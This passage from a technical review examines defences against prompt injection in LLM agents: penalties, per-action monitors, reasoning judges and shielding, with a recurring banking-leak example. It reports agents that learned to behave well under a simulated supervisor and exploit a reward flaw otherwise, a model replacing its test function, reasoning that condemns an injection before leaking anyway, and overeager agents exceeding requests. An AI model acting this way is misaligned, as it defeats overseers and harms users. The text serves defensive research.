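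*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) likewise treats blocking an injection as valuable only if the agent still completes the user task. In *GPT‑Red* (2026), a summary of the work for a general audience, OpenAI reports that it tested GPT-5.6 for excessive refusals and that the model's normal capabilities were unaffected.

### Side actions that nobody planted

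GPT-Red and ARLAS both depend on someone knowing in advance what the side action will be. If a check only detects emails to a particular address, an agent that copies the bank statement to a public folder will pass. A check for the planted goal would also not penalise harmful actions that were not part of any injected instruction.

ARLAS looks for exact pieces of the private data in tool calls. It would miss a password the agent had encoded, and it cannot detect a changed payee. In runs without an injection, it still counted leaks in 2% of the original model's runs and 3% after training. These could be false alarms or cases where the agent entered private data unprompted, but the agent is penalised either way.

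A check for one specific tool call can be just as narrow. Yang, Ou and colleagues built a test set from successful attacks and discarded any in which the agent reached the attacker's goal with a different tool from the one specified. That makes the tests easier to score, but a training check with the same rule would miss side actions that used a different tool.

The judge in AgentSafeEvo applies general rules to the whole run instead of checking for a preset goal. For example, it checks whether the agent disclosed private data unnecessarily or followed an untrusted instruction with side effects. Wang, Wen and colleagues instruct it to count an unsafe act even if the agent later reverses it, so changing a payee and then restoring it should still count. This approach could penalise a side action that nobody expected, but only if the judge detects it. The detection rate in the break-even formula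 then depends on how well the judge assesses each situation.

An agent trained on planted goals may also learn a general rule, such as not following instructions in the material it reads. GPT-5.6's results on agentic coding and other unfamiliar material suggest that this happens to some extent. But learned resistance can also depend on superficial features of the training attacks. Yang, Ou and colleagues rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks so that the side action came several steps after the injection, without changing the attacker's goal. Attack success against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist a fixed set of injections, rose from 6.2% to 20.8%. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

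### One score for many actions

Like any score for the whole run, the penalty does not identify the action at fault. If the banking agent lists the March transactions, emails the statement, adds up the payments and reports the total, the all-or-nothing reward gives all four steps an advantage of −0.77, although only the email was wrong.

Comparing runs within a group corrects some of this. If all eight runs begin with the same step of listing the transactions, the positive and negative advantages for that step cancel out. The steps after the email don't cancel, because they occur only in runs where the agent has already sent it. Training therefore makes the agent less likely to finish the user's task after a mistake. ARLAS avoids this by ending the run as soon as the agent leaks data, but it still penalises the steps before the leak. A delayed side action makes the problem worse, because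 more harmless steps come between the injection and the harm.

The penalty can also discourage thoroughness, because an agent that reads more encounters more injections. Until the agent learns to ignore them, its more thorough runs will lose reward more often, and it could improve its score by reading less. Requiring the correct total limits this only when the missing records affect the answer, so it doesn't protect extra reading done as a precaution. More runs per task would not help, because the link between reading more and obeying more injections is not due to chance.

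## Can a monitor on each action make the side action costly?

A penalty on the whole run makes harmless steps share the blame for a harmful one. A per-action monitor can avoid this because it judges each tool call separately, before the tool executes it. The monitor is usually a second language model, and its verdict depends on three things:

$$m_t=g(u,\,H_t,\,a_t)$$

Here u is the user's request, H_t is the record of the run so far, and a_t is the call the agent proposes at step t. The verdict m_t is 1 if the monitor flags the call and 0 if it doesn't. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller version that can also take the tools' descriptions as input and distinguishes three levels of risk.

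In variant A of the banking example, the agent proposes to email the bank statement to an outside address. Adding up payments doesn't require sending anything, so the monitor should flag the call. In variant B, the agent proposes to change the payee of a standing payment. Answering a question about past spending doesn't require any change to the account.

Variant B would be harder to catch if the user had asked the agent to increase the rent payment. The agent would then have a good reason to edit that payment, and the attacker's payee could be the only wrong detail in the call. *ToolFence* (2026) calls this within-tool hijacking, and a monitor that checks only the tool's name would miss it.

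*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor, also called Task Shield, that checks whether a call serves the user's task rather than whether it is harmful. This matters for variant B, because changing a payee can look harmless. The monitor lists the user's instructions and scores how much the proposed call contributes to each, from 0 to 1. It flags the call if the scores add up to zero. Intermediate steps count as contributions, so an agent asked to book a meeting room may first check which rooms are free. The monitor also applies the test to instructions in tool results and warns the agent about any that don't serve the user.

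### Blocking at run time

Developers can use the monitor's verdict at run time or during training, and most of the evidence is about run time. At run time, the software can refuse to execute a flagged call, which protects the user but leaves the model unchanged. During training, the developer can subtract a penalty from the reward for each flagged call.

In the AgentDojo tests described earlier, Lee and colleagues measured how often the suite's "important message" attack succeeded with and without Task Shield.

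| Model | No monitor | Task Shield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.62% | 11.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.83% | 12.33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.02% | 0.11% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.60% | 2.21% |

On Qwen3-235B, the agent's final answer left out the injected action in 92% of the successes that remained, compared with 79% without the monitor.

Jia and colleagues' results show that Task Shield makes an agent less likely to complete both the user's task and the injected instruction. Without it, GPT-4o carried out the injected instruction in 62.50% of attacked banking runs and completed the user's task in 69.44%, so it must have done both in at least 31.9%. With Task Shield, it carried out the injected instruction in 6.25% of runs, so it did both in at most 6.25%, and it completed the user's task in 82.64%. They ran each task only once and used the same model as agent and monitor. They also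 acknowledge that an attacker could design injections to fool the monitor too.

Whether the user's task gets done depends heavily on what happens after the monitor blocks an action. Mou and colleagues used the same trained monitor, TS-Guard, to compare ending the run with telling the agent what was wrong and letting it continue.

| Agent on AgentDojo | Attack success | User task completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
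| GPT-4o, no monitor | 56.16% | 26.87% |
| GPT-4o, run ended | 0.95% | 20.79% |
| GPT-4o, feedback given | 1.16% | 42.78% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no monitor | 17.59% | 42.57% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, run ended | 1.05% | 36.46% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, feedback given | 1.79% | 42.72% |

Feedback stopped nearly as many attacks as ending the run did, and the agents completed more of their users' tasks. On another benchmark, attacks on the Qwen agent succeeded 86.5% of the time without a monitor, 26.04% when the monitor returned only a safety rating, and 7.00% when it also explained its verdict.

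*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit with a monitor that checks calls against formal rules. The monitor reduced the success rate of direct prompt injections from 57.9% to 5.9%. Feedback led to fewer repeated attempts at blocked calls than a bare denial did, and raised task success for four of five models.

Per-action monitors are also in everyday use. According to documentation quoted in Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), a separate model checks each action Anthropic's coding agent proposes against the user's request before the action runs. Anthropic announced in August 2026, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that this had become the standard setting on several of its plans.

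None of these results shows that the agent's own tendency to obey injections has weakened. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about external safeguards in general, and adds that evaluations rarely measure attempted violations. The original behaviour remains if the developer removes the monitor or the agent uses a tool that the monitor doesn't cover.

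### Why blocking need not teach avoidance

It might seem that an agent trained with a monitor in place would learn to stop proposing blocked calls. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this depends on the learning algorithm and on whether the block costs any reward. They extend the usual model of reinforcement learning with a function

$$P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$$

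which is the probability that action a is actually executed when an agent with policy π is in situation s. Without a supervisor, this is just the probability that the agent chooses a. With a monitor, it is zero for any blocked call.

Some algorithms learn nothing about the blocks. Q-learning, for example, estimates the value of each action from the equation

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]$$

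where s′ is the next situation, a′ is an action available there, and γ discounts later rewards. P_A does not appear in this equation. Langlois and Everitt prove that, if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, Q-learning settles on the behaviour that would be best with no supervisor at all. The agent goes on proposing blocked actions indefinitely.

Other algorithms maximise the total reward directly, and these respond to blocking only where it reduces the reward. Langlois and Everitt did not analyse GRPO, but it probably belongs in this group, because it credits the call the model wrote with the score the run later received. If so, the effect in the banking example depends on what happens after the monitor blocks the email.

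| After the block | Reward if the agent would otherwise report the right total | Pressure against trying to send the email |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent continues | 1 | None |
| The run ends | 0 | Same as the all-or-nothing penalty |
| The agent continues and loses λ for the attempt | 1 − λ | Set by λ |

Feedback from the monitor therefore works well at run time but can teach the agent very little in training. An agent that tries to leak the statement, reads the warning and then finishes the sum gets the same reward as one that never tried. To train the agent not to try, the developer has to score the attempt itself, even though the monitor prevented the harm.

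Researchers studying shielding, which means blocking a learning agent's unsafe actions, reached this conclusion earlier. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a shield that replaces an agent's unsafe choice with a safe one. If the unsafe choice receives the reward for the safe one, the agent "never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions". Punishing the unsafe choice instead does not guarantee that the agent will stop making it. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training. Researchers still use blocking during training, and *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers software for adding it.

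*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested both options on a two-player version of Snake, using a shield that blocked moves that risked a collision. Some agents received no signal about blocked moves, while others lost 100 points for each one. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without the shield and 1,000 with it.

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
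| --- | --- | --- |
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty for blocked moves | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield, penalty for blocked moves | 741 | 925 |

With the strict shield, the penalty recovered 78 of the 172 wins that the agent lost by training behind an uninformative shield. The agent trained without a shield did best on its own because it had lost points for collisions. A banking agent trained on a task-completion reward would not learn this way, because leaking a statement does not lower its reward. The monitor's penalty may be the only negative signal available to it.

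Penalising attempts also gives the agent a reason to evade the monitor. In one of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, a supervisor simulates the agent before letting it act for real, and stops it if it exploits a flaw in the reward during the simulation. Q-learning kept trying to exploit the flaw and getting caught. In all 100 training runs, an algorithm that directly maximised reward learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. The simulation gave the agent an easy way to tell when the supervisor was checking, which a monitor on every call would not provide.

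### Subtracting the verdict at the step

A developer can give each call its own reward, −λm_t, and add the task-completion reward at the end. The score for step t is then everything the run earns from that step onwards:

$$G_t=c(\tau)-\lambda\sum_{k\ge t}m_k$$

Four of the eight banking runs obey the injected instruction, and three of the four runs in each group report the correct total. If λ is 1 and the monitor makes no mistakes, then from the point where the agent either sends the email or doesn't, the obeying runs score 0, 0, 0 and −1, and the others score 1, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 0.25, so the obeying runs' advantages sum to −2 (without dividing by the standard deviation).

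The penalty doesn't count towards the steps after the email. For those steps, a run scores 1 if it reports the right total and 0 if it doesn't, and the average is 0.75. In a run that leaks the statement and then answers correctly, the email has an advantage of −0.25, while adding up the payments and reporting the total each have +0.25. The all-or-nothing penalty gave every step in that run −0.77. When the monitor's verdict is applied at the step it judges, training discourages the email but not finishing the user's task afterwards.

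This works only if the training algorithm keeps the scores for different steps separate. If the developer adds all the monitor's deductions to one final score and uses ordinary GRPO, they become another trajectory-level penalty.

Scoring individual turns with a model is an established method. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes TARL, a system in which a language model evaluates each turn during training. TARL improved on strong baselines at tau-bench's customer service tasks, but its aim was better task performance, not resistance to injections. The closest test with injections is CoDeL, discussed in the previous section. Its agent obeyed injections far more often when training left out the safety score for each step.

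### Penalising runs or discarding them

A simpler option is to discard any run that the monitor flags, so that training never reinforces it. In the banking example, a perfect monitor would remove all four runs in which the agent obeyed the injected instruction, so training would neither encourage nor discourage sending the email.

The choice between discarding flagged runs and scoring them zero matters more when the monitor makes mistakes. Suppose it catches three of the four leaks and misses one in a run that reports the correct total. If the developer discards the flagged runs, four of the remaining five succeed, and the missed leak gets an advantage of +0.5. If the flagged runs instead score zero, the missed leak gets +1, but the other three get −1 each. The four advantages sum to −2, so training still discourages obeying the injected instruction.

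Researchers compared the two approaches on a benchmark for reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the intended task. The benchmark covers coding shortcuts, not injections, and the monitors judged whole answers instead of separate tool calls. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on programming problems, but left a loophole that let the model replace the function that tested its code. Without a monitor, about 79% of the trained model's answers passed only because the model had replaced that function. In another 14%, the model solved the problem correctly but replaced the function anyway, which resembles an agent completing the user's task and also carrying out a side action.

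With a perfect monitor, penalising the shortcut reduced it to about 0%, and discarding the flagged answers reduced it to 0.9%. When answers that relied on the replaced tests were discarded, the model still tried to replace the tests, and did so more often as training went on. Attempts that accompanied a correct answer were not penalised.

Imperfect monitors gave less consistent results. When the researchers lowered the perfect monitor's accuracy to 90%, penalised models still used the shortcut in 15% of answers on average, because the model learned it in one training run. A monitor that read the model's internal activity was only about 80% accurate during training, yet penalties based on it kept the shortcut at 0%. A language model judge was right only about half the time but caught 85% to 95% of the shortcuts. Penalties based on its verdicts still protected against the shortcut, whereas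 discarding flagged answers failed in two of three training runs. Under both methods, the judge's many false alarms also made the model learn less about programming.

Models trained by discarding solved slightly more problems than penalised ones when the monitors were equally accurate. In the training runs where the shortcut spread, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to end. That fits Langlois and Everitt's prediction that agents can learn to evade a supervisor, but there were too few such runs to be sure of the cause.

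### False alarms add up

A monitor that is right about nearly every call can still be wrong about many runs. If it wrongly flags a harmless call with probability f, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that a clean run of n calls gets at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a monitor wrongly flags each harmless action with an independent probability of 1%, the chance of at least one false flag in a run of 50 harmless actions is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. If any flag removes the run's whole reward, training penalises that share of the runs in which the agent did nothing wrong. To keep the share to 5%, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in a thousand.

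Subtracting a penalty for each flagged call does less damage, because a clean run averages half a false alarm and each one affects only part of the run. But the expected penalty grows with the number of tool calls. With λ = 1, each harmless call lowers the reward by 0.01 on average, so a 50-call run loses 0.5 and a five-call run loses 0.05. An agent could improve its score by checking fewer records, even if it never obeys an injection.

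gu-log (2026) relays Anthropic's measurements of its coding monitor, which works in two stages. The first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, and the full system wrongly flagged 0.4%. At the lower rate, and if mistakes were independent, about 18% of clean 50-call runs would still contain a false alarm. The second stage also let more harmful calls through. The share of missed leaks in 1,000 synthetic cases rose from 1.8% to 5.7%. In 52 real cases of an agent doing more than the user wanted, the share rose from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic gives examples of such overeager behaviour from its own incident log, including an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. No attacker was involved in these cases, so a check for a planted goal would not have covered them.

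False alarms are also unlikely to be independent. Mou and colleagues found that many monitors flag harmless calls because an injection appears earlier in the run. Their published accuracy figures imply that, on a set of calls from AgentDojo runs, GPT-4o used as a monitor caught all 352 unsafe calls but also flagged 540 of the 868 safe ones (62%). TS-Guard caught 315 unsafe calls and wrongly flagged 64 safe ones (7.4%). Qwen3Guard, a safety model, caught only six unsafe calls.

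A monitor that reacts to the presence of an injection gives training almost no information about whether the agent obeyed it. Suppose a run that ignores the injected instruction makes three harmless calls after reading it. At GPT-4o's false-alarm rate, at least one of those calls is flagged about 95% of the time, while a run that obeys is always flagged. If each flagged run loses 1, obeying lowers the average reward by only 0.05 more than ignoring does. That is too little to offset the advantage in the earlier example, where agents that obeyed completed 80% of their tasks and the others 70%. A penalty on each flagged call would work better, because the email would add its own deduction to those from any false alarms.

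Developers can train the monitor to balance the two kinds of error. *StepGuard* (2026) found that a monitor trained on labelled examples was much better at recognising unsafe calls than safe ones. The paper then used reinforcement learning that gave more weight to whichever kind of call the monitor was getting wrong more often.

### Leaks spread over several calls

Some side actions look harmless when each call is judged separately. Suppose an agent copies the bank statement into a folder of household documents and later gives an outsider access to that folder. A user might reasonably want either action, and only the combination leaks the statement. A monitor that reads the full record could detect the leak, but it would have to take the folder's contents into account when judging the second call. A monitor that reads only the user's request and the current call is much less likely to detect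 it. Scripts cause a similar problem, because a call to run a file may look like part of the task even when the file contains harmful code.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) criticises monitors that learn from labels on single steps. It trains its own monitors on the outcomes of several steps, and to suggest a corrective action as well as detect the problem. *SafeMCP* (2026) predicts whether the next state will be safe, unsafe or critical, where a critical state is one from which some tools would lead to irreversible harm. It removes those tools before the agent can choose them, and blocks any remaining call that it expects to lead directly to an unsafe state. In the folder example, the monitor would have to recognise the copied statement as a critical state and withhold the tool for sharing the folder.

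A monitor that catches the leak may still penalise the wrong step. It would probably flag the call that shares the folder, although the agent had already begun to obey the injection when it copied the statement. Each step's score includes later penalties, so some of the penalty would reach the copying step, but also any harmless steps before it. If the monitor misses the combination, training will penalise the direct email but not the two-step version.

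## Does reviewing the agent's process during training work better?

A per-action monitor checks the call an agent is about to make, while process review checks the reasoning the agent wrote before choosing that call. During training, a second model reads and scores the reasoning at each turn, and the developer adds these scores to the outcome rewards. In the banking example, an agent might read the payment record that contains the injected instruction and write that the user never asked for an email and that the March total doesn't need one. That reasoning would score well, whereas reasoning that treats the email as part of the job would score badly.

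The idea comes from work on mathematics. Researchers at DeepMind in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023 scored each line of a model's solution instead of only its final answer. They could then locate the first mistake and penalise a solution that reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

In principle, scoring each turn's reasoning assigns credit to the step where the agent decides whether to obey. Suppose all eight banking runs look alike until the agent reads the injected instruction. The judge gives that turn's reasoning 0 in the four runs that obey and 1 in the four that don't. If the training algorithm compares the runs turn by turn, the decision to obey gets an advantage of −1 and the decision to ignore gets +1. Turns that score the same in every run get an advantage of zero, so training does not reward or penalise the listing of transactions or the final sum, as the all-or-nothing penalty does.

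### Does the agent decide while it reasons?

Process review can only help if the reasoning affects what the agent does. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Window Is in the Reasoning* by replaying AgentDojo runs up to the point where the agent read an injection, then letting it continue from there several times. If reading the injection determined the outcome, every continuation would end the same way.

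With reasoning switched off, differences between starting points accounted for 91% of the variation in whether a Qwen3-8B agent obeyed the injected instruction. With reasoning switched on, the figure fell to 62%, so much more depended on what the agent wrote next. The researchers also cut the reasoning off partway and resumed from the cut. In banking runs where either outcome was still possible, the first 30% of the reasoning accounted for 36% of the remaining variation, and the first 70% accounted for 62%.

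The experiment involved no training, but it suggests how often a penalty would have any effect under GRPO. With reasoning off, repeated runs disagreed at only 7% of starting points, so in most groups either all of the runs or none of them would obey the injected instruction. With reasoning on, runs disagreed at 28%.

More reasoning didn't always make agents safer. It lowered the attack success rate from 42% to 32% for Qwen3-8B, but raised it from 62% to 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 6% to 51% for a small Nemotron model. Noticing the injection didn't always protect them either. In the banking runs that could go either way, most that obeyed the injection discussed it early in their reasoning, as did nearly half that resisted. A judge that gave credit for mentioning the injection would reward many of the runs that obeyed it, so it has to score what the agent concludes.

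### RETA's three rewards

RETA, the method in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, published in June 2026, trains an agent to justify its calls from the user's request. At each turn, a judge model (Qwen3-14B) checks two things about the agent's reasoning:

- It identifies anything in the latest tool result that tries to redirect the agent away from the user task.
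- It justifies the next tool calls from the user task alone, without relying on instructions in tool results.

Each condition is worth half a point, and RETA averages the scores over the run:

$$r_{\text{reasoning}}(\tau)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} j(\rho_t\mid H_t,u)$$

Here L is the number of turns, ρ_t is the reasoning at turn t, H_t is the record so far, u is the user's request, and j is the judge's score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

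The other two rewards depend on outcomes. The agent gets one point if it does not complete the injected task and another if it completes the user task. Each of these rewards has a weight of 1.0, while the reasoning reward has a weight of 0.5. Like CoDeL, RETA uses GDPO, which standardises each reward separately.

Because RETA averages the judge's per-turn scores, it doesn't assign credit to the step where the agent made its decision. A run with one entirely bad decision in ten turns gets 0.9 for reasoning, and all ten turns then share the same advantage, even though the judge identified the bad turn.

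Training has two stages. First, an attacking model generates injections that work against the undefended agent, and it earns extra reward for strategies unlike those already found. The developers then train the defender on these injections, after a warm-up in which it imitates 2,000 example runs. To make the examples, they collected runs in which the agent had completed both the user task and the injected task. They then had the original model rewrite each run to do only the user task, with reasoning that met the judge's two conditions.

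### How well RETA works

The clearest evidence for this kind of reasoning comes from an experiment that did not use reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to imitate safe responses to attacks, with and without the reasoning. They then tested it on AgentDojo against fixed attacks of types it had not seen in training, and against an adaptive attack in which the attacker kept revising the injection after seeing how the defended agent responded.

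| Model | Fixed attacks succeeded | User task completed under fixed attacks | Adaptive attack succeeded | User task completed without attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 33.3% | 44.5% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Imitation without reasoning | 19.6% | 40.8% | 40.0% | 49.5% |
| Imitation with reasoning | 4.19% | 51.2% | 27.5% | 54.6% |

Adding the reasoning stopped almost four fifths of the fixed attacks that still succeeded after plain imitation. This result supports teaching an agent to reason this way. It doesn't show whether rewarding the reasoning would help further, because no judge scored the model's reasoning during this training.

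The researchers then tested the full system against six adaptive attacks, using 40 cases for each model. They compared it with Meta-SecAlign, which trains on fixed attacks.

| Model and measure | Original | Meta-SecAlign | RETA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, attack succeeded | 32.1% | 12.5% | 2.92% |
| Qwen3-4B, user task completed | 57.5% | 69.2% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, attack succeeded | 14.2% | 5.00% | 3.75% |
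| Llama-3.1-8B, user task completed | 47.1% | 47.9% | 49.2% |

Each model had only a small number of failures in 240 attacked runs. Attacks on Qwen succeeded 7 times against RETA and 30 times against Meta-SecAlign, a clear difference. On Llama the counts were 9 and 12, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also favoured cases where the original model was vulnerable, so the rates don't estimate how often attacks would succeed in ordinary use.

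In the adaptive runs on Qwen, RETA does worse than Meta-SecAlign if the aim is to complete the user task and do nothing else. Meta-SecAlign did this in at least 56.7% of runs (the 69.2% where it completed the user task minus the 12.5% where it took a side action). RETA did it in at most 55.8%, because it completed the user task in only that share of runs. RETA prevented more side actions but finished fewer user tasks, partly because it sometimes rejected data it needed.

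Without an attack, Qwen completed 60.8% of tasks with RETA and 61.9% without it, while Llama completed 45.4% with RETA and 48.5% without it. The added reasoning more than doubled the average time per run in all four AgentDojo settings for both models.

### What the component tests leave open

To find out which parts of RETA mattered, the researchers trained simpler versions of the Qwen agent. The adaptive column uses the attack that was hardest for the full system.

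| Version | Fixed attacks succeeded | User task completed under fixed attacks | Adaptive attack succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained only on fixed attacks | 26.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Trained on the attacking model's injections | 4.19% | 51.2% | 17.5% |
| Full RETA | 2.90% | 59.2% | 7.50% |

Most of the improvement came from better attacks in training. The last row adds both the reasoning and the multi-reward training, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of the process review. The choice of algorithm alone had a noticeable effect. On one type of fixed attack, the attack success rate was 2.4% with GDPO and 5.6% to 8.8% with three alternatives. The drop from 17.5% to 7.5% is also only four cases out of 40.

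The middle row's figures of 4.19% and 51.2% are identical to those for imitation with reasoning in the earlier experiment, although the two models had different training and different results on the other measures. This may be a coincidence or a copying error.

A cleaner test would train two copies of the same agent with the same algorithm and injections, setting the weight of the reasoning reward to 0.5 for one and zero for the other. The published results don't include this comparison.

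### Adding an explicit safety check

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal et al., March 2026) presents MOSAIC, which makes safety reasoning a separate step. In each turn, the agent writes a plan, may then write a safety check, and then either calls a tool or refuses. Refusing ends the run. The model learns when a check is worth writing.

MOSAIC's reward comes mainly from comparing runs. The model attempts each task four times, and GPT-4o reads every pair of complete runs, including the reasoning, and picks the safer and more appropriate one. A run gets one point for each win and half a point for each tie, up to 3. Correct formatting earns up to 2 more points, and overlong turns reduce the reward. Comparing runs lets the judge favour early refusals over late ones. But like RETA, MOSAIC reduces the judgements to a single score per run, so it doesn't test giving credit for individual decisions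 either.

Agarwal and colleagues tested three models on Agent Security Bench, a separate set of simulated tasks. Each cell shows the rate before and after training.

| Model | Injected instruction carried out | Agent refused | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% → 33% | 44% → 61% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 46% → 43% | 31% → 42% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 28% → 39% | 68% → 54% | 78% → 91% |

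The gains against injections were small, and Phi-4 got worse. Before training, Phi-4 refused many harmless requests. The judge's instructions penalised these refusals, so the model became more willing to act in general.

Much of the change in Qwen2.5's behaviour was that it stopped more often. A run ends as soon as the agent obeys the injection or refuses, so the two outcomes shouldn't overlap. Together they accounted for 84% of attacked runs before training and 94% afterwards. The agent could therefore have ignored the injection and finished the user's task in at most 16% of attacked runs before training and at most 6% afterwards.

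Qwen3's jump on ordinary tasks should also be interpreted cautiously, because the benchmark counts a task as complete when the model gives a final answer, and the untrained model often got stuck in long reasoning loops without giving one. On a stricter test, which checks the final state of simulated services, Qwen2.5's accuracy on basic multi-turn tasks rose from 21.0% to 28.5%.

The safety check doesn't seem to have helped against indirect injections. Agarwal and colleagues trained another Qwen2.5 agent with a general reasoning block but no separate check. This agent carried out injected instructions in 24% of runs and completed 94% of ordinary tasks, compared with 33% and 84% for the full method. Agarwal and colleagues write that removing the check increased attack success for both direct and indirect injections, but their detailed results show an increase only for direct ones, from 42%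 to 49%. The check helped more with harmful user requests, raising the refusal rate from 59% to 87%.

The check also cannot explain Qwen3's behaviour, at least on the harmful-request test, where Qwen3 wrote a check on only 0.1% of turns. The comparison of runs is a better-supported explanation. When the judge instead scored each Qwen2.5 run separately, the trained agent carried out injected instructions in 44% of runs, slightly more often than before training.

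### Good reasoning followed by a bad action

RETA's remaining failures show a weakness in scoring what an agent writes. In some of them, the agent stated that the injected goal was untrusted and then called the tool that achieved it. RETA's developers did not publish a count, but they attribute the problem to a reward that never directly checks whether each call follows from the reasoning before it. In their formula, the judge receives the reasoning, the earlier record and the user's request, but not the call that comes next.

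The eight banking runs show what this could do in training. Suppose two of the four obeying runs condemn the injection before leaking the statement, and the judge gives their reasoning full marks. The other two reason badly at that turn. Three of the four obeying runs and three of the four others report the correct total, as before. RETA's weights then give these advantages to runs that get the total right:

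| Run | Injected task avoided | User task completed | Reasoning | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Condemns the injection and ignores it | +1.00 | +0.58 | +0.29 | +1.87 |
| Condemns the injection, then leaks | −1.00 | +0.58 | +0.29 | −0.13 |
| Reasons badly, then leaks | −1.00 | +0.58 | −0.87 | −1.29 |

GDPO later rescales the sums, which doesn't change their order. Training still discourages both leaks, but barely discourages the one that follows good reasoning. An agent could improve its score by learning to condemn injections while leaking just as often. More generally, training against a judge can teach a model to satisfy the judge instead of doing the task. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reruns the same test to look persistent.

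A mismatch between reasoning and action also appears in agents that have had no process review. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 classify 634 turns from the hardest attack settings, in which Qwen3-8B had just read an injection. In 30.9% of the turns, the agent's reasoning didn't mention the risk. In 47.0%, the agent recognised the risk but did not successfully defend against it in that turn. Only 22.1% combined a sound judgment with a safe action. Some of the agents in the 47.0% recovered later or never completed the attack, so that figure is not the rate at which agents obeyed the injection.

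The same work also found that changing the reasoning usually changed the action, which is a reason for optimism. Dong and colleagues trained a detector on the model's internal activity. When it detected signs of an injection, they inserted a short passage at the start of the agent's reasoning, telling it to stick to the user task. This reduced the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B, without changing the models' parameters. In a further 4,260 defended runs of Qwen3-8B, the attack succeeded in 108 despite the passage. In these runs, the agent typically repeated the right principle but then acted against it.

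Inserting the passage on every turn lowered the completion rate on ordinary tasks for all six models tested. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 65.6% to 54.3%, but it was 69.1% when the detector controlled when the passage was inserted.

Some decisions do not appear in the agent's reasoning. In one banking case from Jia, Liu and colleagues, the injected instruction was to change the account password. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had mentioned neither the password nor the injected text, and had concluded only that the user's message was unclear. It then changed the password, as did all four continuations from that point. Six models predicting the outcome from the reasoning all rated the danger near zero.

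### Scoring the call as well

RETA proposes a reward at each step based on whether the call follows from both the user task and the reasoning before it. In the banking example, a judge that penalised both kinds of leak equally would bring each leaking run with a correct total to −0.92, so condemning the injection before leaking would not raise the reward. If the training algorithm also kept each turn's score separate, the penalty would fall mainly on the turn with the leak.

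CoDeL already does part of this. Yang, Ou and colleagues instruct its safety judge to grade each step by what it does, regardless of what the agent says. The judge also reads the attacker's text and a record of what a clean agent did. Developers have both for injections they plant themselves, but not for side actions nobody anticipated.

Judging an agent's calls may also be easier than judging its reasoning. Jia, Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 the agent's actual calls and asked them to distinguish runs that obeyed the injected instruction from runs that resisted it. The models scored 0.97 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o often failed to tell planted actions from requested ones. Waiting for the calls leaves little time to intervene at run time, but training only needs the judgment before the next update.

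However, a judge that scores calls is a per-action monitor, so it can again raise false alarms and miss leaks spread over several harmless-looking calls. Reading the agent's reasoning could help catch such leaks if the agent wrote down why it was copying a statement into a shared folder. It would not help if the agent gave an innocent reason or none.

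## Can training punish injected actions without making agents ignore useful directions?

Every penalty described so far requires knowing which directions in a tool result the agent should disobey. The developer knows this during training, having planted those directions. But once the agent is in use, it finds useful and injected directions in the same kinds of emails and web pages. An agent that refuses every direction, including a website's request for a confirmation code, can't finish some of its tasks.

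A penalty alone doesn't teach the agent to tell injected instructions from useful directions. If every direction in the training tool results is an injected instruction, an agent that ignores all of them earns the same reward as one that ignores only those the user's task doesn't need. Nothing in training then favours the second, more helpful rule. The OpenClaw experiment had the opposite problem, because its training didn't favour the cautious rule.

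The usual tests barely measure whether a defence makes agents ignore useful directions. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks that require the agent to change its plan because of something it reads. They built 60 tasks that all require this, each with at least one useful direction from a third party. With no defence, GPT-4o completed 53.3% of them when there was no attack, and attacks on it succeeded 37.8% of the time. PIGuard, a filter that screens tool results for injections, cut attack success to 1.7%, but it also cut task completion without an attack to 10.0%. CaMeL, which fixes the agent's steps from the user's request before the agent reads anything else, reduced both figures to zero.

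### What separates a useful direction from an injected one?

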